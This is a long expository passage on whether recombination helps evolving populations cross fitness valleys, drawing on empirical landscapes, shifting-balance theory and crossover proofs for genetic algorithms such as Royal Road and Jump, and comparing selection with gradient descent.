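Whether recombination helps thus depends on the shape of the landscape, and researchers have measured a few small ones. In *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* (2008), de Visser, Park and Krug used two sets of 32 strains of the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. Each set contained every combination of five mutations, four of which were the same in both sets. They measured fitness by how fast a colony's radius grew. The unmutated strain was the fittest in both sets, but one landscape had three lower peaks and the other had two.

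The researchers then simulated populations that started with all five mutations and could evolve back toward the unmutated strain. On one landscape, recombination gave at most a small early advantage and then delayed the escape from a local peak. The delay became severe when r reached about 0.1. A two-locus formula had predicted that recombination would hinder escape when r was above about 0.04.

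On the other, more complicated landscape, recombination was also mostly harmful, but at some intermediate rates, and with enough new mutations, it helped populations reach the best genotype sooner. Very large asexual populations moved from one local peak to a second and only then to the best genotype. Recombination let the population skip the second peak, which more than made up for taking longer to leave the first.

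These results are weak evidence about landscapes in general. De Visser and colleagues measured each strain only twice. Some of the peaks were statistically significant, but no single reversal from harmful to helpful was significant after correction for the number of tests. They also chose mutations that are easy to detect in the laboratory and harmful to the normal strain. Mutations that spread during adaptation may interact differently, and a sixth locus might provide an uphill path around a valley.

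A much larger landscape gave the opposite result. In *Recombination Accelerates Adaptation on a Large-Scale Empirical Fitness Landscape in HIV-1*, Moradigaravand, Kouyos and colleagues (2014) used a statistical model of how 1,859 mutations affect the virus's ability to replicate. Trevor Hinkley and colleagues had earlier fitted the model to laboratory measurements of about 70,000 virus sequences. In simulations, recombination sped up adaptation over a wide range of population sizes and mutation rates, and more recombination always helped more. The benefit shrank when the researchers weakened the interactions between mutations, so it depended partly on these interactions.

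The model may miss fitness valleys because it includes interactions between pairs of mutations but not among three or more, predicts only 54.8 per cent of the variation in fitness, and is unreliable far from the reference sequence. Moradigaravand and colleagues therefore kept their simulations close to that sequence. They compared fitness after 100 generations, which could miss later trapping, so the result is compatible with a temporary advantage of sex.

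Population size can also reverse the result. *The Effect of Bacterial Recombination on Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes with Limited Peak Accessibility* (Moradigaravand and Engelstädter, 2012) examines nearly 16,000 versions of a landscape with four loci and one peak, in which up to ten of the 14 intermediate genotypes are very unfit. In an infinite population, recombination slowed adaptation on the vast majority of them. Such a population contains every genotype almost from the start, so recombination does not have to supply missing combinations. In the simulated finite populations, recombination usually sped up adaptation, because the benefit of pooling mutations outweighed the damage to good combinations.

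### Jumping between peaks

With more than two loci, recombination can combine genotypes from two fitness peaks into a fitter one, a possibility the two-locus model leaves out. Crona (2018), in *Recombination and peak jumping*, describes a four-locus landscape on which a population starts at 0000 and mutations lead uphill to two separate peaks, 1100 and 0011. The best genotype is 1111, but every genotype with exactly three mutations has low fitness, so an asexual population at either peak has to wait for a rare double mutant. If organisms from the two peaks mate, however, some of their offspring are 1111.

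In this case, both parents can be common genotypes that selection has already favoured, whereas in the two-locus valley recombination has to join two rare, unfit ones. Recombination also changes several loci at once, so it can produce offspring on the far side of a fitness valley even if no ancestor was ever in the valley.

The new genotype still has to survive mating with the old ones. Crona proves that its share of the population will grow on average if the fraction of organisms that recombine each generation is below

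(w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂)

where w₁ is the fitness of the best genotype and w₂ that of the second best. If these are 1.2 and 1.1, the limit is about 4 per cent. This is a cautious limit, and the genotype may also spread at somewhat higher rates.

Crona suggests that an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics has such a landscape. Four mutations separate the original form, TEM-1, from a variant called TEM-50. Of the 16 possible combinations, eight have turned up in patients: the original, all four single mutants, two double mutants and TEM-50. Crona interprets the absence of triple mutants as a sign that they are unfit, which would match the example, but they might also exist in bacteria that nobody has sampled.

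Peak jumping requires a population to occupy both peaks at once. In a well-mixed population, one peak genotype tends to displace the other, through higher fitness or chance, before the two can recombine. Crona's simulations therefore focus on populations divided into groups that sometimes mix.

### Divided populations

The idea that division helps populations cross valleys goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who proposed his "shifting balance" theory in the early 1930s. In his account, a species consists of many small groups with little migration between them. Drift carries one group into a valley, selection then takes it up a higher peak, and its members spread the new combination to the other groups.

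Drift is far stronger in small groups. In a standard model, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent has a chance of about 1 in 170 of taking over a group of 100 organisms, but only about 1 in 2.3 million of taking over a group of 1,000. Ten groups of 100 produce as many new mutations as one group of 1,000, so the mutation takes over one of the small groups about 13,000 times as often as it takes over the large one.

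In 1997 the biologists Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli argued that there was little evidence for Wright's full process, and that ordinary selection in large populations could explain most adaptations. Spreading the combination from group to group is particularly difficult. When a few AB migrants join a group of ab organisms, recombination with the majority breaks up their combination, as it does for a new AB mutant. Members of a successful group can avoid this if they replace another group entirely instead of mating with it.

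If one successful group can colonize the rest, the species has to wait only for the luckiest group, not a typical one. Weissman and colleagues warn against estimating this wait from the average crossing rate, because even a lucky lineage needs time to grow and acquire both mutations. Very early crossings can therefore be much rarer than the average suggests.

Dividing a population can also help without any drift into a valley. Cooper and Kerr simulated organisms on a square grid, with a landscape like Crona's that had peaks at 1100 and 0011 and a higher one at 1111. When organisms could mate and place their offspring anywhere on the grid, a little recombination sped up the arrival of 1111, but a lot delayed it. When organisms mated and reproduced only with their immediate neighbours, every recombination rate the researchers tested sped up its arrival.

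Cooper and Kerr found two reasons. First, local reproduction slowed the spread of each peak genotype, so 1100 and 0011 often survived together in separate patches, and matings where the patches met repeatedly produced 1111. Second, once a small patch of 1111 had formed, the organisms at its center mated mostly with their own kind, so recombination left their genotype intact. To test the second explanation, the researchers used a two-locus valley, prevented rare AB organisms from mating with AB neighbours, and gave them random mates instead. Frequent recombination then blocked the crossing almost completely, as it did in the well-mixed population.

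They also repeated the simulations on the two fungal landscapes. When organisms could mate anywhere on the grid, recombination slowed or prevented the arrival of the best genotype on both. With local mating, recombination never slowed or prevented it on the landscape where lower peaks can recombine into genotypes with an uphill path to the best one. On the other landscape, a high recombination rate still caused a delay. Local mating thus protects new combinations on any landscape, but having patches at different peaks helps only if mating between them produces offspring in a better position on the landscape.

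### Whether sexual populations can cross wide valleys at all

Some adaptations might need three or four mutations that are all harmful until the set is complete. *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* (Trotter, Weissman and colleagues, 2013) concludes that sexual populations can produce such adaptations, perhaps often, by using mutations that were already present but had little effect. This was in question because frequent recombination makes it hard for a population to acquire even a pair of mutations that are harmful separately, and larger sets seem impossible.

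Some cellular mechanisms hide the effects of mutations in normal conditions and reveal them when the organism is under stress. Biologists call these hidden mutations cryptic. Selection against a harmful mutation is weak while it is hidden, so it can drift to a higher frequency than one whose harm is exposed. When the environment changes and the mutations start to have effects, some may already be near the frequency above which recombination assembles the full combination more often than it breaks it up.

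The number of possible combinations matters even more. If 200 sites in the genome vary, they form 19,900 pairs but about 65 million sets of four. A given set of four is much less likely to spread than a given pair, but there are over 3,000 times as many sets of four that might be useful.

Trotter and colleagues modeled this by drawing the frequencies of the cryptic mutations from a model of weak selection, then exposing the mutations to strong selection and recording how often complete sets took over. They multiplied this chance by the number of sets available. With 10,000 organisms, free recombination, and enough variation that had been well hidden, more than half of the adaptations that spread required two or more mutations. For a population of a million with mutation rates based on fruit flies, they estimated that about 100 million sets of four mutations would be available after a single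 change in the environment.

The estimate assumes that a set of four mutations is about as likely to form a useful combination as a single mutation is to be useful. If each additional mutation made a useful combination orders of magnitude less likely, the larger number of possible sets might not compensate. The model also gives the chance of crossing at least one of a very large number of valleys. Any particular set of four remains very unlikely to spread, so a sexual population that often acquires complex adaptations may still never find a specific one.

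## What has been proved about crossover in search algorithms

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-offs in search algorithms of their own design, where they can count every step and sometimes prove how many a search needs. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of 0s and 1s, and makes new ones by mutation and crossover. With a population of μ strings, each n bits long, a standard version works like this:

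```
fill the population with μ random strings
repeat until the best string is good enough:
    with probability p:  y = crossover of two strings from the population
    otherwise:           y = copy of one string from the population
    flip each bit of y with probability 1/n
    z = the worst string in the population (picked at random among ties)
    if y scores at least as well as z, replace z with y
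```

In uniform crossover, the offspring y takes each bit independently from either parent with equal chance. Theorists usually measure an algorithm's running time in fitness evaluations, the number of strings it has to score.

In this algorithm a new string never replaces a better one, and making an offspring does not use up the parents, so crossover cannot cause the loss of the best combination. In sexual populations it can. In the two-locus valley, frequent recombination destroyed AB genotypes by splitting A and B between different offspring. Theorems about genetic algorithms of this kind therefore measure how quickly crossover can assemble a combination and leave out the difficulty of keeping it.

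### The Royal Road functions

John Holland, who introduced genetic algorithms, explained their power with the building-block hypothesis. It says that a genetic algorithm finds short pieces of good solutions in different strings, and crossover joins them into longer and better pieces. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland proposed test functions designed to isolate this process.

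The simplest, R1, scores a 64-bit string by dividing it into eight blocks of eight bits and adding 8 points for each block made up entirely of 1s. An incomplete block adds nothing, even if it has seven 1s. Completing a block is therefore joint assembly, and combining finished blocks from different strings is pooling, which crossover ought to do well.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers on R1. A hill climber keeps only one string at a time. The genetic algorithm found the best string after 61,334 evaluations on average. Two of the hill climbers moved only when changing one bit raised the score, and neither ever found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. The third flipped one random bit at a time and kept the result unless the score fell. It needed 6,179 evaluations, about a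 tenth as many as the genetic algorithm.

Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, attribute the difference between the hill climbers to the plateaus in R1, large regions where the score stays the same. The successful hill climber can wander across a plateau until it happens to complete a block. It never has to accept a lower score, because R1 has no valleys. Completing a single block of eight takes it about 301 evaluations on average. Once some blocks are complete, mutations that fall inside them are wasted, so the later blocks take longer, and the expected total is about 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8), or 6,550.

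The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of hitchhiking. When one string completed a block, its copies soon filled the population, carrying any 0s the string had elsewhere. The 1s that other strings had at those positions disappeared, especially close to the finished block, where crossover seldom separated the 0s from the block. The strings in the population were then no longer independent attempts at the missing blocks. Howard and Sheppard (2004), in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, note that researchers have offered several explanations for the failure, so hitchhiking may not be the only cause.

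Mitchell and colleagues analyzed an idealized genetic algorithm to find out how fast crossover could be in principle. The algorithm draws a random string at each step and copies any finished block into a saved string. For eight blocks of eight, it needs an expected 256 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8) evaluations, or roughly 700. With N blocks, it is about N times as fast as the hill climber, because each new string is a fresh attempt at every block. Nobody could use it in practice, because they would have to specify the blocks in advance.

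A real genetic algorithm can come closer to this ideal with a large population and slow selection, which keep any one string from taking over. But the requirements conflict, because selection must also be strong enough to preserve finished blocks, and mutation must be frequent enough to supply variety without breaking them. In a preliminary test, Mitchell and colleagues used a 128-bit function with smaller rewards, a population of 500 and more frequent crossover. The genetic algorithm took about as long as the hill climber to complete a first block, but was much faster at completing adjacent pairs and groups of four. It also reached groups of four about twice as often. Neither algorithm completed a group of eight within a million evaluations.

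### Crossing with a random string

Crossover might improve a genetic algorithm because it changes many bits at once rather than because it combines good parts, in which case a large random change might work just as well. In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* (1995), Jones proposed a control to test this. The algorithm runs as usual, except that it crosses each chosen parent with a newly generated random string instead of another member of the population. This keeps the crossover operation the same but uses a partner that carries nothing selection has favoured.

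If the search does as well with random partners, crossover is acting as a large mutation, and a search without a population could do as well. Jones called this control "headless chicken crossover", and on some problems it matched or beat ordinary crossover. *Subtree Crossover* (1997) applied it to genetic programming, where the candidates are computer programs represented as trees and crossover swaps branches between them. Two versions of the control did at least as well as ordinary crossover.

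The outcome depends on the problem, so these results do not show that crossover is always just a large mutation. But they do mean that comparing a genetic algorithm with and without crossover gives weak evidence for pooling or joint assembly.

### The Jump function

On some functions, crossover provably does better than any random change could. The best-studied of these functions is Jump, which Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener used in 1999 for one of the first proofs that crossover can help. The score of a string of n bits rises with each 1 until the string has n − k of them, then drops sharply. Only the string of all 1s scores higher than the strings with n − k. With n = 100 and k = 4, a string with 96 ones scores 100, strings with 97, 98 and 99 ones score 3, 2 and 1, and the string with 100 ones scores 104.

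Each of the nearly four million strings with exactly 96 ones is a local peak. Crona's landscape with peaks at 1100 and 0011 and the best genotype at 1111 has a similar structure on a small scale. Reaching a peak is easy, but from there a search has to change four particular bits at once. A mutation changes only those four bits about once in 260 million attempts. In general, mutation alone needs on the order of nᵏ evaluations.

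Suppose instead that two peak strings have their 0s in different places. They differ at eight positions, and at each of these one parent has a 1. Uniform crossover takes the 1 every time with a probability of 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256. If the parents share some of their 0s, crossover cannot remove those, and mutation has to flip them in the same step. The chance of success then falls quickly:

| Positions where the parents differ | 0s they share | Chance of the best string per crossover |
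|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 in 256 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 4,000,000 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

The figures omit a factor of about 0.4, the chance that mutation leaves the remaining bits unchanged. Jump easily passes Jones's control. Crossing a peak string with a random string produces an offspring of all 1s with probability (1/4)⁴ × (3/4)⁹⁶, or about 1 in 250 trillion.

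### Why diversity is the bottleneck

In an actual run, the strings in a population descend from a few recent ancestors and resemble one another. If they were independent random peaks, 85 per cent of pairs would share no 0s, and crossover would soon succeed. Only about one mutation in 70 turns a peak string into a different peak string, usually by moving a single 0, so the new string differs from its parent at two positions. All peak strings have the same score, so selection does not favour the unusual ones, and random replacement removes many of them before they can diverge further.

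This limits what theorists can prove about the plain algorithm. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that no single string takes over the population completely. But those proofs don't rule out that the strings differ at very few positions, so the best general bound for crossover at ordinary rates is near nᵏ⁻¹, only one factor of n better than mutation alone.

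An algorithm can do much better if it deliberately preserves differences between strings. Ren, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Diversity Provably Helps in Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization*, changed only the rule for removing a string. When more than two strings tie for the worst score, the algorithm finds the two that differ most and removes one of the others. This change replaces the power of n with a factor of 4ᵏ. The fastest algorithms with strong diversity maintenance need on the order of 4ᵏ + n log n evaluations, where the first term is for the jump and the second is for climbing to a peak.

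Opris and Antipov left the removal rule alone and changed the choice of parents. When their algorithm uses crossover, it regularly picks the two strings that differ at the most positions. Their bound is on the order of 4ᵏ n log n. For n = 100 and k = 4, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants, the bounds are:

| Algorithm | Order of the bound | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | nᵏ | 100,000,000 |
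| Plain genetic algorithm | nᵏ⁻¹ | 1,000,000 |
| Crossover of the most distant parents | 4ᵏ n log n | 118,000 |
| Crossover with strong diversity maintenance | 4ᵏ + n log n | 720 |

Opris and Antipov show that mating distant parents helps to build up diversity, which most earlier proofs had left to mutation. It also helps at the end, when a well-matched pair produces the best string. Suppose the most distant pair in the population differs at four positions. If it is the only such pair, the algorithm may soon remove one of the two by chance and lose the progress. But when the two mate, an offspring has a 1 in 16 chance of being an exact copy of the first parent and the same chance of being a copy of the second. Either copy can form another pair at the same distance, and so can some offspring that match neither parent. As such pairs accumulate, random removal becomes very unlikely to eliminate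 them all. That leaves time for a mutation to produce a pair that differs at six positions, and the process repeats until the two strings in the most distant pair have almost no 0s in the same positions.

The constants matter at this size because the proof applies only to populations of at least 640 × 4ᵏ⁻¹ × ln n strings, which is about 189,000 here. Scoring the initial population would therefore take more than the 118,000 evaluations in the table. That count also excludes the work of finding the most distant pair. The figure for the plain algorithm is an upper limit, so that algorithm may be faster. Opris and Antipov cite experiments in which the greatest distance between strings grew over time even without special parent selection.

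All of these methods still need many evaluations to cross wide gaps. With n = 100 and k = 10, 4ᵏ is about a million and nᵏ is 10²⁰. Opris and Antipov report a 2025 proof that no algorithm in a broad class using uniform crossover and standard mutation can take fewer than about 4ᵏ evaluations.

### Spending diversity and doing without it

Crossover has to succeed only once on Jump, because the run ends when it finds the best string. Lengler and Offermann (2025), in *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover*, argue that most practical problems require many successes, and that each one reduces diversity. When the offspring of two strings replaces one of them, the two remaining strings differ at half as many positions on average.

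Lengler and Offermann studied LeadingOnes, a function that scores a string of n bits by the number of 1s before the first 0, so a search must solve a long series of equally hard steps. Standard genetic algorithms need on the order of n² evaluations. Lengler and Offermann's algorithm keeps two strings. When one scores higher, the algorithm copies a small random fraction of its bits into the other and accepts the result if the score improves. One bit usually accounts for most of the improvement, so the weaker string can acquire that bit and keep nearly all its other differences. They proved that this algorithm needs at most on the order of n^(5/3) (log n)^(2/3) evaluations.

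Crossover can even help a search that keeps a single string from one round to the next. Each round of the (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm makes λ copies of the current string and flips the same large number of bits, chosen at random, in each copy. The algorithm then picks the best copy and crosses it with the original several times, taking most bits from the original. On Jump, a copy in which all four 0s have become 1s has more 1s than the other copies, so it stands out despite the damage elsewhere. Crossover can then keep the four useful changes and undo the rest.

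*Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) tightened an earlier bound on how long this takes, which was (n/k)^(k/2) times a factor that grows exponentially with k. For n = 100 and k = 4, (n/k)^(k/2) is 625, compared with 100 million for mutation alone. This is separation, and it requires no lasting diversity, but it does require many heavily altered copies in each round and a landscape on which a copy with the right changes can be identified even when it is damaged.

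### How many generations recombination can save

Bounds for Jump apply to a single function. Varun Kanade proved a more general theorem in 2011, using a model of evolution from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In this model, an organism computes a function of its surroundings, such as whether to release an enzyme given which chemicals are present. Its fitness is how closely this function agrees with an ideal one.

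The theorem connects evolution with a restricted kind of learning. The learner can only propose a function and receive its average agreement with the target, within some tolerance. It never sees individual examples. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, calls this a correlational statistical query. A learner can make many queries in parallel if none depends on the answer to another.

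Kanade proved that if a learner can learn a class of functions in T parallel query steps, then the class can evolve with recombination in O(T log²(n/ε)) generations, where n is the number of inputs and ε is the remaining error. If one parallel step is enough, n is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, this comes to about 133 generations, ignoring constants. A lineage that tested 1,000 inputs one after another would need at least 1,000 generations. The faster evolution requires a larger population, because different members have to test different changes at the same time before recombination combines the useful ones.

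Recombination does not make any more classes of functions evolvable in this model, where "evolvable" means that the required number of generations and population size grow no faster than a power of the problem's size. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that mutation and selection alone can evolve every class that a learner can learn efficiently with correlational queries. Selection with recombination also depends only on agreement with the ideal function, so a learner could simulate it with the same queries. Parity functions indicate whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd. Reyzin explains that no learner can learn them efficiently with statistical queries, so they are one class that cannot evolve efficiently in Valiant's model, even with recombination.

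### Recombination and traits that depend on many genes

Kanade's theorem is about speed. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues later proved, in *Satisfiability and Evolution* (2014), that under certain conditions recombination can spread a trait that requires a particular combination of genes, even though frequent recombination might be expected to break up that combination.

Their model has n genes with two alleles each, and a rule that determines which genotypes have the trait. The rule can be any Boolean function, meaning any division of the genotypes into those that satisfy it and those that do not, as long as at least one does. A population of N organisms then almost surely ends up consisting entirely of organisms with the trait, and the number of generations is at most a polynomial in n, N and 1/ε. The theorem requires the following:

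- Organisms with the trait have fitness 1 + ε, and all others have fitness exactly 1.
- The advantage ε lies between 1/N^(1/3) and 1/n.
- Recombination is free, and each offspring receives each gene independently, according to how common its alleles are in the population.
- The trait is already present in a fraction of at least 1/N^(1/4) of the initial population.

The last two conditions are restrictive. Drawing each gene independently is a good approximation only when selection is weak. The required initial fraction is at least 1/N^(1/4) and usually well above it. For ten genes, an advantage of 5 per cent and a billion organisms, the theorem's full formula requires about 31 per cent of the population to have the trait at the start. With a trillion organisms, it still requires about 6 per cent. The guaranteed time is also enormous, growing with n⁸N⁴, though Livnat and colleagues expect better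 proofs to reduce it substantially.

Suppose the trait requires both A and B, and half of the population has each allele. Half of the organisms with A also have B, so A carries an average advantage of ε/2 even though it does nothing by itself. The same is true of B, so both alleles become more common, and so does the trait. For rules of this kind, where adding a favoured allele can never remove the trait, Livnat and colleagues proved a much faster rate in an infinite population. With ten genes, an advantage of 5 per cent and the trait initially in a tenth of the population, at least 90 per cent of the population has the trait after 21,000 generations.

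Other rules give selection no initial direction. If the trait appears when an organism has exactly one of A and B, and both alleles are at 50 per cent, then A provides the trait in half of all genomes and removes it in the other half. In an infinite population, the allele frequencies would never change. In a finite one, chance makes one allele slightly more common than the other, and selection then increases the difference.

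The theorem is compatible with the finding that frequent recombination can stop a population from crossing a fitness valley, because the model of Livnat and colleagues has a plateau in place of the valley. In the two-locus valley, A had an average advantage of x(s + 2δ) − δ, where x is the frequency of B, s is the advantage of the complete pair and δ is the harm from having only one of the two. In their model, an incomplete combination is no worse than any other genotype without the trait. For a trait that requires both A and B, δ is therefore zero and A's average advantage is xs, which is never negative.

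Another difference is that the theorem assumes many organisms already have the combination, while a population that has to cross a valley begins without it. In the two-locus model, selection would favour both alleles if they started above the threshold frequency, even with harmful intermediates.

A change in the environment can provide such a start, much as in Trotter and colleagues' model of hidden mutations. Livnat and colleagues take their example from Conrad Waddington, who in 1953 exposed fruit fly pupae to heat and found that some of the adults lacked a vein in their wings. He bred only from those flies, and over the generations the proportion with altered wings rose to nearly 100 per cent. From the fourteenth generation, some flies had altered wings without any heat treatment. Livnat and colleagues suppose that the change requires a particular allele at each of about ten genes at normal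 temperatures, but fewer of these alleles under heat. On this account, heat made the trait common enough for selection to act on, and recombination among the selected flies then produced some with all the alleles, which had altered wings even at normal temperatures.

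## What one gradient step combines, and where a single path gets stuck

An ordinary training run has no separate lineages to recombine, but each gradient step still combines improvements across the network's weights and across the examples in a batch. It computes a useful direction for every weight and then moves them all. The gradient helps much less with changes that are useful only when made together, because it measures only the slope at the network's current position.

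### Every weight at once

Suppose a network has n weights and its loss is

L(w) = ½Σ(wᵢ − 1)²

The loss is lowest when every weight equals 1. The weights do not interact, so the loss resembles the fitness landscape on which effects add. The slope for weight i is wᵢ − 1. If all the weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step moves each to 0.1.

With two weights, that step lowers the loss from 1 to 0.81, while changing only one would lower it to 0.905. In an asexual population, the two changes might arise in competing lineages, but gradient descent makes both in the only copy of the network.

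Gradient descent's advantage over random search grows with the number of weights. Each gradient step multiplies the loss by 0.81 however many weights there are, so 22 steps remove 99 per cent of it. A random search changes every weight by a random amount and keeps the result only if the loss falls. Even with the best size of change, each trial shortens the distance to the target by a fraction of only about 0.2/n on average, where n is the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, this search needs about 11,400 trials to match the 22 gradient steps. Computing a gradient takes only a few times as long as computing a loss, so gradient descent still needs far less computation.

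Random search is slow because selection responds only to the total effect of each change. A change from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.05) lowers the loss to 0.956, so the search keeps it, even though the change to the second weight was harmful and hitchhiked on the first. The gradient has a separate sign for each weight, and a gradient step would raise both, so it separates changes as well as pooling them.

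A gradient step averages the effects of the examples in a batch. If one example pushes w₁ up and another pushes w₂ up, the step raises both. If two examples push the same weight in opposite directions, their effects offset each other and only the net effect remains.

When weights interact, these benefits depend on small steps. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and both weights start at 0. Raising either weight to 1 reduces the loss from 0.5 to zero, but raising both brings it back to 0.5. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises both, because it computes each slope as if the other weight were fixed. A learning rate of 0.5 takes both weights to 0.5, where the loss is zero. The yeast mutations in MTH1 and HXT6/HXT7 follow the same pattern, since each is beneficial alone but they are harmful together. Yeast cannot avoid the problem by taking a smaller step, however, because a cell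 cannot acquire half of a mutation.

### Allele frequencies that climb a slope

Under some conditions, a sexual population behaves much like a set of weights under gradient descent. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) tracks the frequency of each allele instead of the number of each genotype. It assumes an infinite population with random mating, free recombination, no mutation and one copy of the genome per organism. It also assumes weak selection, with every genotype's fitness between 1 − s and 1 + s for some very small s. Under these assumptions, recombination soon makes the alleles at different loci almost independent, so the allele frequencies are enough to describe the population.

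In each generation, an allele's frequency x changes to

x′ = x(1 + sm) / (1 + sm̄)

Here m is the allele's average effect on fitness, in units of s, across all the genetic partners it occurs with, and m̄ is the average of m at that locus. Chastain and colleagues call an allele's average fitness its mixability. Computer scientists use the same rule, which they call multiplicative updates, to learn which of several options works best.

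For a locus with two alleles, the change in an allele's frequency x equals x(1 − x) times the slope of the population's average fitness, divided by that average fitness. All the allele frequencies therefore change at once in the direction that raises average fitness, much as a gradient step changes all the weights at once, but each changes more slowly as its locus loses variation.

The alleles that do best on average need not form the best genotype. Suppose s is 0.01 and the fitnesses are 1 for ab, 0.99 for Ab and aB, and 1.01 for AB. If A and B each have a frequency of 20 per cent, about 4 per cent of the population is AB. An asexual population with these proportions would end up entirely AB. In the sexual population, as in the two-locus valley, A does badly while B is rare. Its m is −0.6 and that of a is −0.2, so A falls to 19.94 per cent in one generation. B falls in the same way, and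 the population ends up entirely ab. It would have reached AB if A and B had both started above one third.

When recombination is free and selection is weak, the whole population follows a single path through the space of allele frequencies and can get stuck on a local peak. The population may also lose much of its diversity. Chastain and colleagues proved that for random fitness values there are, on average, many equilibria that preserve a large share of the alleles, but they did not prove that populations reach them.

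### Selection by small random steps

Selection can also approximate gradient descent without recombination. Suppose an organism divides into an exact copy and a mutant, and only one survives. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and fitter mutants survive more often. If a mutation that raises some trait by 0.01 survives 51 per cent of the time, and one that lowers it by 0.01 survives 49 per cent of the time, the trait rises by 0.0001 per division on average. Mutations that do not affect fitness survive equally often in both directions, so their effects cancel out on average. The average change is therefore in the direction of the fitness gradient.

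*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* works this out for a single neural network. Each trial adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every weight. The search accepts the change if the loss falls, and otherwise with probability e^(−βΔL), where ΔL is the rise in loss and a larger β makes the rule stricter. As σ approaches zero, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. For example, if σ is 0.01 and β is 1,000, the learning rate is 0.05.

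The equivalence holds for the average direction of movement but not for the amount of computation, because the noise is large. If the rule never accepts a rise in loss, the average downhill movement per trial is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The noise has a variance of σ²/2 in every weight, so in a network with a million weights its total length is about 700σ, nearly 1,800 times the downhill movement. Averaging over independent runs would reduce the noise, but making it as small as the downhill movement would take about three million runs.

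Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove a related result for a search that tests many random changes on one batch and keeps the best. As the number of changes tested approaches infinity, the best one approaches the SGD step for that batch. The proof requires a smooth loss surface, a nonzero gradient and a very low learning rate. They also give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. With 1,000 weights, the chance is about 1 in 60 million for 80 degrees and about 1 in 10¹⁵² for 45 degrees. A search of any practical size is therefore far from the limit in the theorem.

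Neither result covers recombination. The single-network result leaves out populations whose members exchange information, and Kucharavy and colleagues exclude genetic algorithms because these combine parts from several candidates. Their model also assumes that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises, which rules out clonal interference.

The argument about tiny mutations extends to a population that recombines, under further assumptions. Mixing must be thorough enough for each mutation to spread or disappear according to its own effect on fitness. The mutations must also be so small in effect that none changes the effect of another, and fitness must not depend on the rest of the population. Each mutation that spreads is then a small step that points uphill on average, and so is their sum. But these assumptions remove epistasis, and with it the fitness valleys where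 recombination might affect what evolution can reach.

Calling selection and SGD equivalent is also open to the objection that the same result holds for many methods with little else in common. When mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, the gradient is the only direction the problem singles out, so almost any search that compares nearby points will follow it on average.

The noise in SGD also differs from random mutation because it comes from the choice of examples, so it can link weights together. If a model's output depends only on w₁ + w₂, every example pushes both weights by the same amount, whereas mutation moves them independently. Selection's effective learning rate also depends on the steepness of the slope, while plain SGD uses a set number. Popular optimizers such as Adam also rescale their steps, but this difference can matter because different optimizers train at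 different speeds and find solutions with different properties.

With steps of realistic size, selection also has an advantage. It depends on the loss after each change, so it would reject the move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that gained nothing in the example of interacting weights, whereas the gradient gives no indication that the move would fail. The equivalence is therefore good evidence that both processes follow local slopes, but it provides little evidence about how they behave away from that limit, including how they cross valleys.

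### Bits per generation

We can also compare the two processes by how much information each step supplies. In a textbook on information theory, MacKay (2002) models a population whose genomes each have G bits. Every bit has a good state and a bad state, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and then the fitter half survives.

Without sex, children differ from their parents only by mutation. Once most bits are good, most mutations are harmful, so mutation lowers average fitness before selection raises it again. At the best mutation rate, the population gains roughly 1 bit of information per generation.

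With sex, each child takes each bit at random from one of its two parents. This does not change average fitness, but the number of good bits varies from child to child, like the number of heads in G coin tosses. The standard deviation is of order √G, and keeping the fitter half raises the average by a similar amount. The online summary *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains the removal of harmful mutations in the same way.

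For a genome of 1,000 bits that starts half good, MacKay's equations give about 80 generations to perfection with sex and about 2,000 without, or an average of 12 bits per generation compared with half a bit. For a genome of 100 million bits, √G is 10,000, so the advantage of sex would be far larger.

The fast rate requires a population not much smaller than √G. Otherwise, bad bits spread to every member and recombination cannot remove them. The population must also already contain the good bits. In the 80-generation example, the genomes start out random, so about half the population has the good version of any given bit, and sex only has to sort existing variants.

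Estimates of how much information a genome can hold also depend on the model. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, assumed a gain of 1 bit per generation and one copying error per 100 million DNA letters. It concluded that at most 100 million letters of the human genome, or 25 megabytes, could be meaningful. An addendum reported that a simulation with recombination had not matched this result. In a second version of the simulation, by Wei Dai, the information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. MacKay's model has the same property. With one error per 100 million letters, the limit would be around 10¹⁶ letters, far above the 3 billion in the human genome.

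### The dispute over additive fitness

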